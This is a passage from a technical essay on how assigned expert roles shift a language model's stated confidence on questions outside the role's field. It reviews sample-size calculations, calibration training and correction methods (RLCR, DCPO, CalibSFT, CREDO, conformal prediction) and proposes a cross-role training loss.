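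Spillover inherits the noise of both measurements. The last row assumes that the two changes are uncorrelated.

| Three-point change in | Assumption about paired differences | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | SD of 10 points | 90 |
| Confidence | SD of 15 points | 200 |
| Confidence | SD of 20 points | 350 |
| Accuracy | 5% of answers change correctness | 440 |
| Accuracy | 10% change | 870 |
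| Accuracy | 20% change | 1,740 |
| Spillover | SD of 15 points and 10% change | 1,070 |

A study with 200 questions could therefore detect a three-point rise in confidence but miss an equally large fall in accuracy. If 10% of answers switched between right and wrong, the fall would be statistically significant only about 27% of the time. Otherwise, the researchers might report that accuracy was unchanged and leave part of the spillover out of their estimate. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes the general point that small test sets can reliably detect only large differences in accuracy.

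With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would extend about 4.4 points either side of the estimate. With the roughly 70 expert biology questions that Xu and colleagues used, it would extend about 7.4 points. Researchers who want to claim that accuracy is unchanged should show that the interval excludes any change large enough to matter. Ruling out a change of three points in either direction would take about 950 questions, slightly more than detecting one. Comparing ratings of identical answers with and without the role takes only about 200, because accuracy is fixed.

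A pilot should check the assumed 15-point standard deviation. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude's repeated ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro but 12.7 on the harder GPQA questions. Even if the role has no effect, the difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, or 18 points on GPQA. Averaging four ratings in each condition would halve that to nine.

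Repeated answers help with accuracy too. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The researcher must first average the repeats for each question, because ten answers to one question aren't ten independent questions. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the behavior being measured.

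Testing four experts in three outside fields each means making 12 comparisons, and some could look significant by chance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that correcting for this raises the number of questions needed. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by 12, and each comparison would then need about 75% more questions, or 1,870 for spillover. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, offers a single statistical model that handles several conditions on the same questions. The paper compares different language models, but the method would also suit one model in different roles.

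None of the four fields has enough questions for a separate spillover estimate, even without the correction. Together they have 3,168 questions, so the main analysis could be chosen in advance as the average spillover across all the distant pairings. Using nine prompts (four experts and five controls) on 1,070 questions would require about 9,600 answers, each with a confidence rating.

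## Training and correcting confidence so that it follows the domain

If a test found that a cardiologist role added nine points of unjustified confidence on tax questions, a developer could retrain the model, correct its confidence afterwards, or stop using the role for such questions. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but almost always without roles. Of the existing methods below, only Hu and colleagues' gate and Luz de Araujo and colleagues' prompts deal with assigned personas, and neither study measured confidence. The other studies don't appear to have tested their methods under an expert role, but they do show how well better calibration in one field carries over to another. A method that fails when only the subject changes will probably also fail when both the subject and the role change.

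### Confidence targets from repeated answers

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state confidence numbers based on their own track records. They built each training example in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to a question.
2. Find the most common answer and the share of the ten that agree with it.
3. Look up how often the most common answer is right across all questions with that level of agreement.
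4. Add random noise of up to five points either way, and train the model to give its most common answer with the resulting number as its confidence.

The third step, the lookup, accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. Training GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement scores instead gave an ECE of 0.23 to 0.37 on the three sets of training subjects, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the lookup. AUROC was about the same either way. The noise didn't improve calibration, but it led the model to use 81 different confidence values on trivia questions instead of 12.

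The model is trained on its own answers, right or wrong, so it learns nothing new about the subject. Accuracy therefore barely changed on new questions from the datasets used in training (MMLU-Pro, grade-school mathematics and trivia), while ECE fell by 0.57 on average and AUROC rose by 0.17.

Those gains overstate what a user would notice. The researchers removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed. This cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answers in mathematics from 46% on the full set to 23% on the test set. A model that usually reports 90% confidence looks much worse on these questions than on an ordinary mix.

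### Fields outside the training data

After training the models on all three original sets, Steyvers and colleagues also tested them on medical questions (MetaMedQA), legal questions (LegalBench) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
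| GPT-4.1-mini, law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, medicine | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, law | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, misconceptions | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The paper describes the improvement in new domains as reliable, but calibration on questions about misconceptions got worse in both models. Training may have taught the models to report low confidence, because the training data overrepresented questions they tended to get wrong. They answered about 80% of the misconception questions correctly, so low confidence would have made them underconfident there. This is a guess, because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

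After confidence training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.61 to 0.20, but its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. The model reported lower confidence outside trivia but barely improved at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The same training cut its accuracy in mathematics from 21% to 6%, so confidence training can also reduce accuracy outside the training subject.

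Training a model to be less confident overall wouldn't remove a role's effect. Suppose a model answers 60% of tax questions correctly with or without a role, but reports 78% confidence with no role and 86% as a cardiologist. Training that lowers both confidence figures by 16 points leaves 62% and 70%. Both are closer to the model's accuracy, but the role still adds eight points.

Learning one way of expressing confidence doesn't reliably improve another. Steyvers and colleagues trained some models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This didn't improve the confidence numbers the models gave for single answers, and training on the numbers didn't improve the choices. Training on both tasks together helped more, lowering Llama's expected calibration error to 0.05 in medicine and 0.03 in law. Likewise, a model trained to keep its confidence number steady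 across roles might still sound more certain when writing as a cardiologist.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy targets prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on correctness, nothing discourages confidence in wrong answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and found that its mean confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 88% to over 98%.

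Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
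|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If that chance is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when c = p. The expected reward is then p², so the model still gains by answering better. It can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, because the reward for that is zero.

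But because the error is squared, the penalty for small errors is very small. If a role raised a calibrated model's confidence by eight percentage points, the expected reward would fall by only 0.08², or 0.0064. RLCR would therefore do little to train away a modest effect from a role, even if the training prompts included roles.

### From general knowledge to medicine and back

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompt the model to list the plausible answers and assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. On open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above" to cover any other answers. They take the most probable answer as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence. Without any training, this reduced GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) on open-ended questions to 0.100, from 0.277 when the model was asked for a single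 answer and confidence number.

They then used RLCR to train Qwen3-4B with this prompt on either HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that each require several facts, or MedCaseReasoning, a set of clinical cases to diagnose.

| Training set | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on MedCaseReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.340 |
| HotpotQA | 0.029 | 0.156 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.244 | 0.104 |

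The paper's figures show that training on general knowledge helped with the medical cases, and that training on medicine helped with general knowledge, though much less. The paper itself says there was no benefit in the second direction. As in the work by Steyvers and colleagues, the model mostly learned a better overall level of confidence. Its AUROC on the medical cases barely changed after training on HotpotQA, going from 0.648 to 0.644.

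After training on medical questions, Qwen3-4B's Brier score improved in 13 of the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, including economics (from 0.160 to 0.141) and law (from 0.322 to 0.297). The exception was mathematics, which already had the best score and hardly changed. Even after training, the score for law was worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by reporting 50% confidence in every answer.

Asking a model to list alternatives also works better for some questions than for others. On olympiad mathematics, where a model usually works toward one answer, accuracy fell from 73% when the model was asked for a single answer to 67% when it was asked for alternatives. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised accuracy to 74%.

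### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like RLCR's makes accuracy and calibration conflict. In an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, but better calibration requires lower confidence. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives one reward for a correct answer and another for stated confidence that is close to a target. Each reward affects only the part of the text it scores.

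The confidence target for each attempt is a weighted average of the share of attempts at the question that were right and the attempt's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If six of eight attempts are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one.

On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128 when trained with DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 when trained with RLCR. DCPO avoided RLCR's loss of accuracy and gave slightly better calibration. Ma and colleagues found similar results for code, but they always trained and tested within the same field.

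The paper doesn't discuss a weakness in the confidence reward, which penalizes the absolute distance from the target. In the example, if the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, its honest confidence is 75%, which is 18.75 points from the target on average. Reporting 87.5% reduces that average to 12.5 points. The reward therefore favors overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right and underconfidence on those it usually gets wrong. The paper's proof that honesty is optimal assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute distance isn't one. Squaring the distance would fix this, because the average squared error is smallest at the average target, which is 75% in the example.

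### Confidence that stays near the top of the scale

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before training, the three models it examined reported confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and did so just as rarely when they were wrong. This is another obstacle because reinforcement learning learns only from the responses a model produces, so it can do little to encourage low confidence values that the model almost never reports. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

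The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 attempts at each question and uses the same kind of mixed target as DCPO. It selects equal numbers of attempts for each target value, so training covers the whole confidence scale. The model learns confidence from all the selected attempts but reasoning only from the correct ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight general sets, including trivia and reading comprehension. These are the average ECEs.

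| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 |

RLCR and DCPO removed more than half of the calibration error in mathematics but only about a third of it elsewhere. Adding CalibSFT removed more than 60% of the error on the general questions. Combined with RLCR, CalibSFT also raised the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across the eight general sets from 0.51 to 0.73. This correlation roughly measures whether confidence follows the domain, although eight sets are few for estimating it.

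CalibSFT isn't enough by itself. Without reinforcement learning afterwards, it lowered ECE on the general questions to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Reading confidence from the output distribution

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid having the model write a number at all. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low, and ends each response with a slot where one of them could appear. It computes confidence from their probabilities at that point:

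c = P(H) / [P(H) + P(L)]

If H has a probability of 0.6 and L has 0.2, the confidence c is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Because c is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can adjust it directly, even if the model never samples a better number. CREDO uses mixed targets like DCPO's, but it scores them with squared error, which doesn't reward exaggerated confidence.

Fan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code and tested each version in both fields. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the methods that have the model state its confidence as a number.

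| Training reward | Mathematics, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on code | Code, trained on code | Code, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.228 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.330 |

RLCR's calibration in mathematics was almost as good after training on code as after training on mathematics. But its calibration error on code tripled when it was trained on mathematics instead of code. DCPO did even worse after training on mathematics, with calibration on code no better than that of a model rewarded only for correctness. A developer who tested only transfer from code to mathematics would wrongly conclude that domain shift wasn't a problem.

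After training on code, CREDO had the lowest ECE of the four methods in mathematics, at 0.117, and Fan and colleagues report that it was also the best calibrated on code. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they found that RLCR was better calibrated than DCPO even within the training field. DCPO was more accurate in both studies.

CREDO might still be vulnerable to roles, because its two probabilities depend on everything earlier in the prompt, including "You are an expert cardiologist", and nothing in the training teaches the model to ignore that sentence. CREDO also requires access to the model's weights for training and to token probabilities afterwards, which rules it out for many developers who use closed models. The evidence on reinforcement learning comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may transfer calibration better or worse.

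### Sets of answers for an unfamiliar field

Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and replaces its single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It uses questions with known answers to decide how large the sets must be. The guarantee depends on new questions resembling these calibration questions, so a method calibrated on cardiology may miss the chosen rate on tax questions.

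Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adjust the threshold for the new field. Their method needs labeled questions from the old field but only unlabeled ones from the new field:

1. Convert all the questions to embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Train a classifier to tell old-field questions from new-field ones, and use its output to weight the labeled questions. A cardiology question that looks like a tax question gets a high weight.
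3. Add one imaginary question with an infinitely bad score, and give it a weight equal to the highest real weight. This makes the method more cautious when few labeled questions resemble the new field.
4. Score each labeled question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
5. Set the threshold at the lowest score that covers 90% of the total weight.
6. For each new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

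Suppose 100 labeled cardiology questions include 92 with a score of 0.60 and eight, about medical bills, with a score of 0.85. With equal weights, the 92 easier questions make up 91% of the total weight (92/101), so the threshold is 0.60 and the set includes options with a probability of at least 40%. If the billing questions each get a weight of 3 because they look more like tax questions, the total is 92 + 24 + 3 = 119, and the easier questions make up only 77% of it. The threshold rises to 0.85, and the set now includes options with a probability of at least 15%.

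Lin and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models on MMLU questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another in all 272 ordered pairs. With the standard method and a 90% target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. The weighted method raised median coverage in every model. It helped most where coverage had been worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate, though it made the prediction sets modestly larger.

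The guarantee is weaker than the usual one because coverage can fall below 90%. The size of the shortfall depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two fields, and measuring that difference requires labeled questions from the new field. A large set also signals the model's uncertainty to users without improving its answers.

A role can cause a second shift by changing the probabilities the model gives to the same tax question, and reweighting the cardiology questions can't correct that. Including the role in the embedded text could make things worse, because if it appeared only in the new prompts, the classifier could separate the two groups by that sentence and ignore the subject. A developer should therefore collect the labeled scores using prompts that contain the same role users will encounter.

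### Declining to answer or dropping the role

A model can also decline questions it is likely to get wrong. I-CALM, a prompting method, encourages this by telling the model how answers and abstentions are scored. With the two-point penalty for wrong answers that Ghosh and colleagues used, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Under the same scheme, a penalty of k points sets the threshold at k/(1 + k), so a four-point penalty raises it to 80%.

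Payoffs only help if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two, and the model has a 60% chance of answering a tax question correctly. With no role, it estimates 60% and abstains. If the cardiologist role raises its estimate to 70%, it answers and loses 0.2 points on average. But the model's decision to answer may not follow its stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that models declined to answer questions despite reporting high confidence. Testing stated payoffs under different roles would show whether a role changes the model's decisions as well as its reported confidence.

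A developer can instead accept or reject answers according to their confidence. When Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident half of the answers in mathematics, 98.6% were right with CREDO, compared with 95.2% with RLCR and 71.2% with the untrained model. A role that raised confidence equally on every question wouldn't change which answers were in the top half, but it would push more wrong answers past a fixed cutoff of 80%. If the role raised confidence on tax but not on cardiology, tax answers would also displace better cardiology answers in the top half.

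Hu and colleagues' gate switches a persona off where it doesn't help, which fits their finding that personas can improve the style of open-ended answers while reducing accuracy on factual questions. But a gate that responds to the quality of answers could miss spillover. If the cardiologist role raises confidence on tax questions by eight points without changing accuracy, nothing in the answers would trigger the gate.

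The gate could apply only to the confidence rating. The model would answer as a cardiologist, and a second prompt without the role would ask how likely that answer is to be correct. In the invented example that separated answers from ratings, this would reduce spillover from nine points to the three that came from the answers themselves. It requires an extra call to the model but no training. Answer-Free Confidence Estimation also separates answering from rating, but it doesn't rate the answer the user receives. The prompts that Luz de Araujo and colleagues wrote to make personas behave better use less compute, but they helped only the largest models.

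### A proposal for training across roles

None of these training methods teaches a model that a role is irrelevant to whether its answer is right. The following recipe, which is a proposal and has not been tried, would do so by showing the model the same question under several roles:

1. Choose questions from many fields. Pair each one with no role and with two roles drawn at random from a list of matched experts, mismatched experts, an expert with no named field, and non-experts.
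2. Sample ten answers to each question under each prompt, and record the share that are right.
3. Fine-tune the model to report confidence that matches its accuracy under each prompt, with examples from the whole confidence scale.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for any change in confidence between prompts that a change in accuracy doesn't match.

For one question, let c_p be the model's mean confidence in role p and a_p the share of its answers in that role that are right. The quantity to minimize is

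loss = Σ (c_p − a_p)² + μ Σ [(c_p − c_none) − (a_p − a_none)]²

The first sum runs over every prompt and measures ordinary calibration. The second runs over the roles and squares the spillover formula for a single question. Home-domain questions belong in the second sum too, because unjustified confidence is also an error there. The weight μ sets how much a role's effect matters.

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time with or without the role, but reports 60% confidence with no role and 68% as a cardiologist. The first sum is 0.0064. With μ set to 5, the second adds 0.032, so the eight-point rise produces six times the loss it would under the first sum alone. Sampling ten answers gives a noisy estimate of accuracy, but the noise doesn't change which confidence level minimizes the expected loss.

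Neither sum is enough alone. A small effect from a role adds little to the first sum. The second would be zero for a model that reported 95% confidence under every prompt but was right 60% of the time.

Pairing roles with questions at random keeps the model from learning to be highly confident whenever it is given a medical role. If medical roles always came with medical questions it answered well, the model could learn this pattern, and the training would cause spillover instead of preventing it.

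The recipe needs 60,000 sampled answers for 2,000 questions with three prompts each and ten answers per prompt, three times as many as it would need without roles. The test should use fields and roles that were both absent from training, because calibration has transferred unevenly between fields so far. A model that succeeds with a new cardiologist prompt on familiar tax questions might still fail with an architect role on questions about shipping law. The test should also include decisions to abstain, since Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence training doesn't reliably carry over from one task to another.

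### Whether this would suppress role-play

One objection to this training is that people sometimes want a role to change how confident a model sounds. A novelist may want a chemist as sure of himself as Linus Pauling was about vitamin C, and a medical school may want a simulated patient who is confidently wrong about the cause of a symptom. Even a careful portrayal can conflict with the training, because a cardiologist should sound hesitant about tax even where the model knows the answer.

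The conflict is smaller if the penalty applies only to a confidence estimate that the model gives out of character. The simulated patient can insist that the chest pain is indigestion, while a separate field records that the model gives this a 5% chance of being correct. DCPO and CREDO show that training can reward a confidence estimate separately from the text before it. The question used to get this estimate should be about how likely the answer is to be correct, not how sure the character feels.

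That separation may be incomplete, because the estimate and the prose come from the same weights. When Fan and colleagues stopped rewarding the written analysis of confidence that precedes the slot, accuracy also fell, so training one part of a response can affect another. Training a model to ignore roles in its estimates could make its characters blander. Researchers could check by comparing role-play before and after training, using tests such as *CHARM* and ratings from people who use the characters.

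A separate estimate also doesn't help a user who never sees it. Someone who asks a cardiologist assistant about tax and reads a fluent, assured answer would be misled even if a hidden field recorded 60% confidence. For assistants that give advice, the developer should display the estimate or train the wording to match it, even though this weakens the portrayal somewhat. In fiction, the character's misplaced confidence may be what the user asked for. The sentence "You are an expert cardiologist" can introduce either kind of conversation, so the developer has to specify which.
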